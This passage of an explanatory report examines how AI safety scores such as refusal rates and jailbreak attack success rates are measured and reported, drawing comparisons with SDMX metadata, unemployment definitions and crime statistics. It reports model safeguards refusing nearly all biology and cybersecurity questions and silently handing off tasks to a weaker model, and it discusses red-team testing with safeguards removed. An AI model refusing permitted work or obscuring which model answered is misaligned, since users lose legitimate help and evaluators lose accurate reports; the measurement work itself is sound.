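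Scores also depend on the test settings. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting because most usage resembles it, and capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety and capability scores then describe the model under different conditions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the claude.ai app, where a system prompt gives it safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A fair comparison with a rival model would have to test both models in their apps or both through their programming interfaces.

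The choice of denominator can make the same safeguards look lenient or strict. When a user asks Claude Fable 5 about certain topics, the safeguards send the query to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted these handoffs in under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, gives higher figures from outside testers. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. All three figures can be right. If 4% of sessions involve biology or cybersecurity, and the safeguards trigger in every one, the rate is 4% of all sessions and 100% of the sessions on those topics.

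These rates can also change after a developer publishes them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that two months after launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A refusal rate for biology questions from June would therefore be out of date by the end of the summer, although the model still had the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which at least lets readers check for corrections.

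A similar problem arises before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that card, lists among OpenAI's own highlights that the company adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Any score from before the adjustment comes from a version that customers never used, so readers need to know which version each result belongs to.

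### A checklist for model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what model reports should contain, and its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they liken STREAM to CONSORT, the guidelines medical researchers follow when reporting clinical trials. In the terms of official statistics, STREAM is a list of reference metadata, although it is written for people to read and does not itself provide a machine-readable format.

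The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test. The first category (threat relevance) requires the developer to explain what danger the test is supposed to detect, state which scores would confirm or rule it out, and give a sample question with a response. The second category (test construction, grading and scoring) covers the number and type of questions and who or what judges the answers. If the judge is an AI model, the developer should state whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or other automatic judges.

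Model elicitation, the third category, covers the exact model version, the active safeguards and the testers' techniques. Model performance covers the uncertainty around the 60%, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. For baseline performance, the developer should give a comparison, such as the score of human virologists, or explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate. Results interpretation, the last category, includes the developer's conclusions about risk, the evidence that would prove those conclusions wrong, any notable disagreements about them, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

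Each criterion has a set of minimum elements and a set of further elements. A report that lacks any minimum element gets no credit, one that contains them all partially satisfies the criterion, and one that also contains all or most of the further elements fully satisfies it. Developers can leave out details that might help someone build a weapon, but McCaslin and colleagues recommend that they show these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party.

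STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, so a bad test can still do well if it is reported well. The first version also excludes red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It therefore applies to dangerous-capability scores but not to attack success rates. A similar standard for jailbreak tests would need to cover the number of attempts per goal, the rule for combining their results, and the judge's error rates on each model.

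The criteria also differ in how much they help readers compare developers. Readers can't compare two virology scores without knowing the question format and elicitation method behind each. Knowing how long staff had to interpret the results may help readers decide how far to trust the company's conclusions, but it doesn't make the scores more comparable. Two reports could therefore satisfy the same number of criteria and differ greatly in how useful they are for comparison.

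### The audit of three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to examine the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the audit could not test whether they followed it. The models are now several generations old. The audit's results are a baseline for judging later reports.

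Two analysts separately assessed most of the tests in each report. They compared the text with every applicable criterion, noted the passages that supported their verdict, and wrote a short explanation. All three researchers then met to resolve disagreements, settling a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the assessment.

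This is a careful procedure for a task that Reed and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. But all three of them had helped write STREAM, so we can't tell from the audit whether people who had no part in drafting the criteria would interpret them the same way. A company or regulator would need to know that before relying on the ratings.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, and the audit's summary covers 23. Eight of those were each fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were each partially satisfied by at least one. No report satisfied the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or specific conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

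The total of 16 out of 23 combines the best parts of all three reports, so no single report achieved it. Scores for individual tests were generally much lower. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues conclude that the companies could improve by copying one another's good practices. This seems right for the 16 criteria that at least one company had already met, but for the other seven there is no example to copy.

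All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work, but their methods and reporting differed in ways that the test's name and three percentages would not show. Only Google published confidence intervals, and it left out the human experts' scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. Google and OpenAI also used an early variant with slightly different questions, and OpenAI chose an easier answer format than the one the test's creators later recommended.

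Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results, the model outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, adding scores from another source can create a new comparability problem. In this case, the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model had.

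The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other developers had not released a report for their leading model, or had included too little about biology for a useful assessment. The audit therefore probably gives too favorable a picture of the industry. Safety indices such as the Future of Life Institute's cover more companies but usually examine each one in less depth. Readers can use such an index to identify companies that publish little, but a good overall grade does not make a company's jailbreak score comparable with those of other companies.

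An audit of this kind can show that a report leaves out information readers need. If one developer doesn't disclose its elicitation methods, for example, readers know not to rank its score against a rival's. But the audit can't confirm that a published score is right, because a developer whose test questions had leaked could still describe the test in full and receive full credit. A company with a sparse report might have done better testing.

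Fuller reports would not necessarily make the scores comparable either. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. OpenAI discloses the number of items, as STREAM recommends, and keeping the results private prevents models from memorizing the answers. But Google cannot run Gemini on experiments that only OpenAI has, so even a perfect description of Bio-Probe would not let readers compare the two companies' models.

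### Scores before and after safeguards

Two developers can describe their tests completely and still measure different things, because one tested its model before adding safeguards and the other tested it afterwards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that companies must report both results. The score before safeguards indicates what the model could do for someone who got around them, retrained the model or stole it. The score after safeguards shows whether they work, especially against people trying to defeat them.

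Suppose company A reports that its model scored 70% on a weapons-related test without safeguards, and company B reports 5% with safeguards on. B's model may be as capable as A's and score lower only because it refuses nearly all the questions. In that case, a single good jailbreak could make the two models equally dangerous, despite the large gap in their reported scores.

FAR.AI found that reports on an earlier generation of models differed in whether they gave results with safeguards, without them, or both. OpenAI published results with and without safeguards for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and did not publish results with safeguards. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Using these documents to compare Claude 3.5 with Gemini 1.5 would have meant comparing a low-refusal version of one model with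 a safeguarded version of the other. Among developers who let anyone download their models, Alibaba published only basic results with safeguards for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

To show why both numbers matter, FAR.AI tested four models itself. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it asked weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger the safety filters. It then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

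| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 answered the chemistry questions with about the same accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both refused most dangerous requests, but o1 would probably be more useful to someone who got past its refusals. Neither the accuracy score nor the compliance score can therefore replace the other. FAR.AI chose its thresholds for concern, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, only for illustration, so the results do not show which of these models was safe to release. The chemistry questions are also only a proxy for what the models could do without safeguards.

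Developers now sometimes release one model in two configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 this way, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms the same of their successors. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a section on the evaluator METR's report about the capabilities of Mythos 5.2. A capability score for Mythos is weak evidence of what an ordinary Fable user can obtain, even though the underlying model is the same.

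"Before safeguards" can mean several things, because developers use more than one layer of protection. They can train the model to refuse, and can also run classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content and block it. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers versions with full safeguards, a version with the biological classifiers turned off, and a "railfree" version with neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

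One SecureBio test consisted of requests about evading biosecurity screening. With full safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused all of them throughout the assessment. With the classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. All these versions used the same model checkpoint, so the refusal rate on one test ranged from near zero to 100% depending on the safeguards. A system card that reported only the result with full safeguards would have hidden the weakness in the model's own refusals, which anyone who got past the classifiers could have exploited.

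SecureBio also reports that it received access on October 26, shared preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. STREAM includes a criterion on the time available for interpreting results because rushed tests leave more room for mistakes. In this case, an outside tester supplied part of that information.

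Testers who measure capability also have to decide how to score refusals, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that they did so differently for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, included answers from the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam also compared models on the "untouched" tasks, in which the fallback model played no part. In its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to obtain a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

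These rules can produce scores that are far apart. Suppose a model answers 50 of a test's 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 30. The fallback model would answer 15 of those 30 correctly.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Use the fallback model's answers | (50 + 15) / 100 | 65% |
| Leave out | 50 / 70 | 71% |
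| Count as successes | (50 + 30) / 100 | 80% |

Each rule suits a different purpose. A customer who wants to know what the product will deliver should use the 65% score, while a regulator worried about stolen models may prefer the 80%, which is deliberately pessimistic. Leaving out the refusals can bias the score if the model tends to refuse the hardest questions.

A tester may not notice a refusal. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task, and the system recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the response. Anyone who read only the responses would have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's work.

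Developers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the number of correct, incorrect and refused answers instead of a single percentage. From the counts 50, 20 and 30, a reader could calculate three of the four scores in the table. The fourth, 65%, also requires the fallback model's results.

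## Metadata standards in use

Anyone who audits a model report has to search a long document for details such as the number of attempts or which safeguards were on. A metadata standard would put each detail in a fixed place where software can find it, as SDMX does for official statistics. International organizations launched SDMX in 2001, and eight now sponsor it, including Eurostat, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to a 2025 progress report from SDMX, the UN Statistical Commission recognized SDMX in 2008 as the preferred standard for exchanging statistical data and metadata.

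### One unemployment figure in SDMX

In November 2025, the unemployment rate among women in Austria was 5.3%. On DBnomics' *Unemployment by sex and age*, a page that republishes Eurostat's data, this number appears under the code M.NSA.TOTAL.PC_ACT.F.AT. Statisticians need four steps to set up such a code, in an order that the training course *Unit 03 SDMX 3.0 information model fundamentals* sets out:

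1. They write code lists, which contain the permitted values and a short code for each. The list for sex has F for women, M for men and T for everyone.
2. They define concepts, such as sex, age and country, and link them to the code lists. As *Information model*, a guide for programmers, explains, a concept without a code list can follow a format rule instead, such as a maximum length.
3. They combine the concepts in a data structure definition. *The role of SDMX in official statistics*, a paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), describes this as a list of dimensions and attributes with their code lists. Dimensions identify a figure, and attributes add information about it.
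4. They create a dataflow, a named stream of data that follows the structure, such as monthly unemployment.

The code for the Austrian figure is its series key, which has one entry per dimension in a fixed order: monthly data (M), no seasonal adjustment (NSA), all ages (TOTAL), percentage of the labor force (PC_ACT), women (F) and Austria (AT). Changing any entry gives the key of a different series. The seasonally adjusted rate, for example, has its own key, which makes it harder to mix up the two by accident.

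Attributes don't appear in the key. In the structure the ECB uses for unemployment data, each value has an observation status attribute, which can mark it as provisional, estimated, or the first after a break in series.

The ECB's structure also has different dimensions from Eurostat's, as its page for the ECB's euro-area unemployment series shows. The Austrian figure would look like this in each:

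| Information | Eurostat's key | ECB's key |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | M | M |
| Austria | AT | AT |
| Not seasonally adjusted | NSA | N |
| Unemployment rate | Implied by the dataset | UNEHRT |
| Percentage | PC_ACT | Outside the key |
| No further breakdown | No entry | TOTAL0 |
| Ages 15 to 74 | TOTAL | 15_74 |
| Women | F | F |

The full key at the ECB would be M.AT.N.UNEHRT.TOTAL0.15_74.F. According to the ECB's *Labour Force Survey Indicators*, Eurostat maintains this structure too, so even a single organization can have two ways of labeling one number.

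A structure map translates keys from one data structure to another. It can specify that NSA in one key becomes N in the other, and that TOTAL becomes 15_74. GCC-Stat's *Data Structure Maps*, a software manual from the statistical center of the Gulf states, explains that one source code can map to several possible target codes, and that the software then keeps those that all the relevant rules share. The software can also show how it derived each new key, so that a statistician can check the result.

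The map translates the labels without changing the number. If the ECB counted people aged 16 to 74, someone could still pair TOTAL with 16_74, and the software would produce a correctly formatted key for the wrong figure. Format checks have the same weakness, since they will reject W as a code for women but won't detect an unusual survey method.

### Quality reports in words

European statistical offices explain how they ran their surveys in written reports, because codes are too short to hold this information. The reports follow the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS), which has 19 main headings, such as accuracy, timeliness and comparability. Morente-Oria (2025) traces these headings to the SDMX glossary. Eurostat created SIMS in 2013 by merging a structure for users of statistics with a more detailed one for producers.

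The European Commission invites member states to apply SIMS but does not require it. Even the structure varies a little, because several reports add their own headings. Eurostat's *Modelling and interoperability guidelines* give the census as an example.

Reports can use standard headings without giving useful information under them. Eurostat's report on monthly unemployment describes overall accuracy as high but lists sampling error, non-sampling error and punctuality as "not available". A reader who sees the Austrian rate fall from 5.4% to 5.3% therefore can't tell from the report whether the change is larger than the sampling error.

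Countries also produce the monthly unemployment rate in three ways, which Eurostat lists in an annex. Austria uses monthly survey data. Belgium sends Eurostat the number of people registered as unemployed, and Eurostat turns it into an estimate that fits Belgium's quarterly survey. Ireland makes a similar estimate itself. The three rates have the same definition and, apart from the country code, the same key. A reader of the annex can see that the methods differ but can't work out what Belgium's rate would have been under Austria's method.

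Statisticians have to produce new numbers to remove a difference. In February 2022, Eurostat published the first EU labor market totals without breaks, which required corrected figures for earlier years. If Eurostat had only added a note about the breaks, readers would have known not to compare figures across them, but the breaks would have remained.

### Evidence on how well SDMX works

The best evidence concerns adoption. *SDMX adoption and use of open source tools* (Bogdanova, Buffett and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of central banks in which 79% of the 52 respondents were using or implementing SDMX, up from 64% in 2015. Only about half of the banks surveyed responded, and SDMX users may have been more likely to respond. Most of the report's contributors work at the Bank for International Settlements, one of SDMX's sponsors.

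The survey shows that organizations can adopt a standard without using it in their internal work. Many central banks work in other formats and convert their data to SDMX just before sending it. While 81% of respondents considered SDMX very or extremely relevant to reporting data, only 38% felt the same about collecting it. Most adopted the standard because they had to report to international organizations, for example under the IMF's data standards. Only 6% had moved to version 3.0, released in 2021, and some were waiting until the recipients of their data required it. The main obstacles were a lack of staff and money and the need to adapt internal software.

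The sponsors make much larger claims. In their business case for statistical agencies (SDMX, 2026), they say the standard lowers costs, reduces errors and improves international comparability, and predict that the reporting burden could eventually fall to nearly zero. They report no measurements of these effects but suggest some that agencies could make, such as counting the manual steps the agencies no longer need.

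Some of the claims are plausible anyway. Automatic checks catch invalid codes before publication, and agencies that share free software don't each have to write their own. The claim about comparability is weaker, because the Austrian, Belgian and Irish rates would all pass the same checks.

### A shared format for AI test results

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, apply the same idea to AI. They present a standard format, or schema, for the results of AI tests, along with a public database of records that follow it. In May 2026 the database contained more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which had originally come in 31 different formats. Each record covers one run of a test and has up to five blocks:

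- **Source:** who published the result and who ran the test.
- **Model:** which model it was and how the testers accessed it, such as through a company's service or on their own computers.
- **Settings:** choices such as the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the maximum length of a response.
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty, and whether a lower score is better.
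- **Individual responses:** an optional file with each prompt, response and verdict.

The field for who ran the test has options such as "first party" for the developer and "third party" for someone independent, but contributors have not always used it consistently. The *Review summary*, a list of comments on the schema from EvalEval, the coalition behind the project, had 79 open comments in July 2026, several of them about this field. One proposed fix covers scores copied by LLM Stats, a website that collects scores from elsewhere. If the site copied a score from OpenAI's report, the field would describe OpenAI's relationship to the model, not the website's.

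Model names are also inconsistent. The count of 22,235 is probably too high, because the list of the 25 most tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. An SDMX code list would have prevented this. For *Evaluation Cards*, a project that builds on the same database, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) had to write software to match the different spellings.

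Contributors rarely need to fill in records by hand. Converters turn the logs of three common testing programs (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI) into records, and volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards. Another converter from EvalEval, the nearest equivalent to an SDMX structure map, translates records into the format of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It carries over the dataset, test name, score and date and adds a link to the full record, so readers who don't follow the link may miss the settings.

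Once the database accepts a record, nobody can edit it. A contributor who finds a mistake either adds a new record that points to the old one or marks the old one as retracted. Earlier analyses therefore remain reproducible, but conflicting scores can also stay in the database, for example when testers used different software. The maintainers do not decide which score is correct. No one had disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues wrote the paper, so the procedure for disputes was still a proposal.

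Unlike the SDMX sponsors, Batzner and colleagues give concrete examples of errors that their records exposed. They reran 14 HELM tests on three older models and compared the results with the official ones, response by response. In one test, both runs had 1,000 examples with matching IDs, but none of the prompts were the same. A change in a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the rerun selected different examples. The researchers noticed because each record includes a fingerprint calculated from the prompt and its reference answer.

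In another test, one model's official responses were blank and scored zero. The model had generated answers, but each began with a line break, which the system treated as a signal to stop. The records showed the blanks, but the researchers had to go through HELM's own files to find the cause.

### How often settings are missing

The schema requires only a few fields, and most records contain little more. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of the 31 formats includes a given field, then took the average:

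| Field | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the test's source | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum response length | 23% |

These averages weight every format equally, regardless of size. The platform is missing or "unknown" in more than 98% of all records. Most records (71%) come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often leave out such details.

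Reuel and colleagues found similar results in a set of about 102,000 scores. They grouped the scores by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, none of the combinations included the agent's plan or its limits on time and messages.

Developers appeared to report test settings less often than outsiders. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because it relies on the field for who ran the test, which contributors filled in inconsistently. An empty field also shows only that the information didn't reach the database, so a developer may have published the temperature in an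 appendix that no converter read.

### An attack success rate as a record

Suppose a company called Northlight tests its model Heron 2 on 200 harmful goals. Its attackers get 20 attempts at each goal and achieve 16 of the goals, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 8%. The table shows what a full record of this result would contain.

| Information | Entry | Does the schema have a field for it? |
|---|---|---|
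| Publisher | Northlight | Yes |
| Who ran the test | First party | Yes |
| Model | northlight/heron-2 | Yes |
| Platform | Northlight's own service | Yes |
| Testing software | In-house, version 3 | Yes |
| Test set | 200 harmful goals, private | Yes |
| Temperature | 1.0 | Yes |
| Maximum response length | 2,000 tokens | Yes |
| Score | 0.08, lower is better | Yes |
| Standard error | 0.019 | Yes |
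| Judge | An AI model and its instructions | Yes |
| Individual responses | Not published | Yes, optional |
| Success criterion | The response gives instructions that would work | No, though the judge's instructions may imply it |
| Attempts per goal | 20, and one success is enough | No |
| Active safeguards | Refusal training and classifiers | No |
| Judge's error rates on this model | Catches 90% of real successes, wrongly flags 3% of failures | No |

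The schema's field for the maximum number of attempts records how many times a model may submit an answer, not how many times an attacker may try. Northlight could put the missing information in the free-text section for additional details, but another company might write "k=20" or "best of 20" for the same thing, and software would not recognize the entries as equivalent.

If a rival reports an ASR of 5% on the same 200 goals, with the same settings and judge, software that compares only the existing fields will find no difference in method and rank the rival's model as safer. The four missing fields might show that the rival's attackers had only one attempt at each goal. The reader would then know not to trust the ranking, but someone would have to run a new test to find out how the rival's model does against 20 attempts.

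The companies could solve part of the problem by publishing more data. If Northlight released the verdict on every attempt, a reader could calculate the average success rate of a single attempt and compare it with the rival's 5%. This is a good reason for companies to fill in the optional block for individual responses, even if they include only the verdicts and not the harmful text. Publishing the verdicts would not correct for a difference in safeguards.

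SDMX's methods suggest how to add the missing fields. The concept "active safeguards" could have a code list with three entries: all safeguards, no classifiers, and neither classifiers nor refusal training. The number of attempts should be a dimension rather than an attribute. Then ASRs for one attempt and for 20 would have different keys, just as seasonally adjusted and unadjusted unemployment do, and software would not put them in the same ranking.

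Reuel and colleagues have built something close to a series key: a path for each score with up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the part of the test and the scoring rule. This separates an accuracy score on algebra questions from one on geometry questions, even if both are reported under the same benchmark name. But the path has no level for attempts or safeguards, so the two attack success rates could still have the same path.

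### Whether to accept incomplete records

Both AI projects accept records with gaps. Reuel and colleagues argue that long forms duplicate work developers have already done for their model reports, and that few people have filled in such forms in the past. Their site shows readers which fields are empty but gives no grades and sets no minimum. Requiring all the basic settings would also have excluded all but 1,763 of their 50,461 combinations, and the incomplete ones still let researchers see who tests what and where information is missing.

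The drawback is that a developer loses little by leaving out an inconvenient setting. If an attack success rate looks better without the number of attempts beside it, the developer can omit that number and still appear in the database. Readers who look only at the scores may not notice the omission.

Requiring complete records would put more pressure on developers, but people can fill a compulsory field with useless answers. The schema requires the name of the testing software, and according to the review summary, contributors who hadn't used a standard program entered a wide variety of answers. One reviewer proposed that they write "unknown" instead, much as Eurostat writes "not available".

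SDMX combines the two approaches. An office can leave parts of its quality report empty, but it can't submit a figure without an entry for every dimension in the key, because no one would know what the figure measured. The same division would suit safety metrics better than either approach alone. The success criterion, the number of attempts and the active safeguards determine what an ASR means, so they should be compulsory. The temperature could be optional at first, and so could the judge's error rates, which many developers may not have measured. A database could still store older ASRs that lack compulsory entries, as long as it left them out of rankings.

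## Shared definitions: what still differs after everyone adopts them

A full metadata record can show that two developers counted refusals differently, but it doesn't remove the difference, as a shared definition is supposed to do. Unemployment is a good test of how well this works, because many countries follow one definition and statisticians have measured the differences that remain.

### Who counts as unemployed

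The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, recommends that countries count people as unemployed if they are above a certain age, without work, available for work and actively seeking it. Governments, employers and unions all had a say in the guidelines. Sorrentino (2000) explains in *International unemployment rates* that the ILO sometimes had to leave the wording vague or offer options so that everyone would agree.

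Sorrentino worked at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had been adjusting foreign unemployment rates to American concepts since the early 1960s. Her study compares how the United States, Canada and Eurostat applied the definition in the late 1990s.

To count as unemployed, a person must first be without work. Anyone who has a job is employed, even if they are looking for another one. Under the ILO's guidelines, even a single hour of paid work in a week is enough to count as employed (DeRock, 2022, *The politics of global statistical harmonization*).

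The American and Canadian surveys counted people as unemployed only if they had been available for work in the reference week, the week the survey asks about. Eurostat also accepted people who could start work within two weeks of the interview.

All three surveys asked whether people had looked for work in the past four weeks, but they differed in what they counted as looking. The American survey counted only methods, such as sending an application, that could lead to a job offer without any further step. Reading job advertisements in a newspaper therefore counted in Canada and Europe but not in the United States. The ILO's list of search methods, which ends with "etc.", includes answering advertisements but doesn't mention reading them.

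The table shows how the three sets of rules classified the same four people. None of them has a job to go to this week, and all are free to work now.

| Person | United States | Canada | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only read job advertisements | Outside the labor force | Unemployed | Unemployed |
| Starts a new job in three weeks and hasn't searched | Outside the labor force | Unemployed | Unemployed |
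| On temporary layoff, expects to return in two months and hasn't searched | Unemployed | Unemployed | Employed or outside the labor force |
| Full-time student seeking full-time work | Unemployed | Outside the labor force | Unemployed |

Statistical offices usually have good reasons for such choices. Canadian students look for full-time jobs in the spring but tend not to start until the school year ends, even if they tell the interviewer they are available sooner. The Canadian office therefore decided that most of them were not yet part of the labor supply. Its choice also left out a few who would have taken a full-time job immediately.

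### How much the remaining differences matter

In 1998, the official unemployment rate was 4.5% in the United States and 8.3% in Canada. Sorrentino used unpublished figures from Statistics Canada and Eurostat to estimate what the Canadian and European rates would have been under American rules. The adjustments below are in percentage points.

| Adjustment to American rules | Canada, 1998 | European Union, spring 1998 |
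|---|---|---|
| Remove people who only read advertisements | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Remove people waiting to start a job who haven't searched | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Remove people not available in the reference week | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Remove 15-year-olds | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Add full-time students seeking full-time work | +0.2 | None |
| Add people on temporary layoff | None | +0.1 |
| Correct for overlaps and for who is in the labor force | None | +0.1 |
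| Total | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The adjustments reduced Canada's rate to 7.5%, which closed about a fifth of its gap with the United States. They reduced the European Union's rate from 10.2% to 9.8%, which closed less than a tenth of its gap. Differences in method therefore explained only a small part of why unemployment looked higher in Canada and Europe.

This is good evidence that a shared definition can work, but the countries shared more than its wording. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Bureau had to make many adjustments to foreign data. It needed fewer large adjustments in the 1980s and 1990s, as more countries began to run regular labor force surveys that asked people directly whether they had looked for work and were available for it. Developers who agreed on a definition of refusal but kept their own judges would be closer to the situation of the 1960s and 1970s.

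Some of the European adjustments are also rough. Eurostat's survey didn't ask people waiting to start a job whether they had looked for work, so Sorrentino assumed that half of them had. She also assumed, based on a Danish survey, that 2% of the unemployed would fail the American availability test.

A small average adjustment can hide larger ones in individual countries. France's rate fell from 12.1% to 11.4% and Italy's from 12.4% to 11.7%, while Sweden's stayed at 8.9%. Such changes could reorder countries with similar rates. Italy's rate fell mainly because of people who looked for work only by reading advertisements, about 5% of the country's unemployed. The Dutch figure for this group was zero, but the Dutch survey recorded only each person's main search method, so it could have missed some of them.

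The adjustments can also change over time. Applying American rules to Canada would have lowered its unemployment rate by 0.2 percentage points in 1980 and by 0.9 in 1996. One reason is that by 1996 more Canadians relied on job advertisements alone, especially people who had been out of work for a long time and had run out of other methods. Reusing the 1980 correction in 1996 would have missed most of the difference. Conversions between two developers' refusal rates could go out of date in the same way, and probably much faster, because each new model declines requests differently.

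Even with perfect data, the size of a gap depends on whose rules the statistician uses. The gap between the Canadian and American rates was 3.0 points under American rules and 3.6 under Canadian ones, because changing the rules affected the two rates differently. But the American rate was lower under American, Canadian and European rules, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any one estimate of the gap.

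### Counting crimes and counting jailbreaks

Recorded crime figures are hard to compare when producers use the same word but have no common rule for counting. Between 2013 and 2017, Europe's highest rates of reported rape were in Sweden and in England and Wales. *LINCS Final Report on Offences Definitions* (2024) quotes the criminologist Hanns von Hofer, who studied Sweden's figures in 2000 and concluded that crime statistics are "very sensitive to the rules applied in the process of construction".

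Aebi (2008), in *Measuring the Influence of Statistical Counting Rules on Cross-National Differences*, follows von Hofer in dividing the causes of differences in crime statistics between countries into three groups. Substantive factors include how much crime occurs and how willing victims are to report it. Legal factors include how each offence is defined. Statistical factors are the rules for turning reports into numbers.

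Several of Sweden's counting rules raise its crime figures. According to Brå, the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, the statistics include every reported event, even if investigators later find that no crime took place. Sweden usually counts attempted crimes together with completed ones. If someone commits the same offence against one victim several times, Sweden counts each occasion, whereas some countries would record a single crime.

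The law also matters. Many European countries require violence for an act to count as rape, but about 40% of the rapes of women reported in Sweden in 2016 involved the exploitation of a vulnerable person, such as someone who was very drunk, without violence. Brå's *Difficult to compare rape statistics in European countries* (2020) estimates that the number of reported rapes in Sweden would fall by three quarters under German law and statistical rules. This estimate combines the legal and statistical factors, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall comes from counting alone.

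The effect on clear-up rates was even larger. In 2017, Germany reported clearing 80% of rape cases, and Sweden 11%. Some countries treat a case as cleared when the police identify a suspect, but Sweden requires a prosecution. Sweden also divides by a larger number of reports. Holmberg and Lewenhagen (2020), in *Reported and cleared rapes in Europe*, adjusted for these differences and got an average of 7% for both countries over 2013–2017.

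European countries divide almost evenly on how to count repeated offences. Aebi found that if a woman tells the police that her husband has beaten her ten times in six months, 18 of 40 countries would record one offence and 17 would record two or more. In the other five, the answer depended on the type of offence. Across six such questions, Aebi found 26 different combinations of answers. Building a concordance table for every pair of countries would be infeasible without detailed data on the individual offences.

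Aebi also found that countries that record a crime when someone reports it generally have higher crime rates than countries that wait until the police finish investigating. The gap was only 2% for all crimes together, but 200% for robbery and 128% for completed homicide. A recording rule is unlikely to double the homicide rate, because police seldom need a long investigation to establish that someone is dead. The two groups of countries probably differ in actual violence too, and Aebi accepts that the comparison can't separate the causes.

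AI testers face nearly the same choices when they count jailbreaks:

| Question | In crime statistics | In a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Do repetitions count separately? | Ten assaults on one victim are one offence or ten | Ten successful attempts at one goal are one success or ten |
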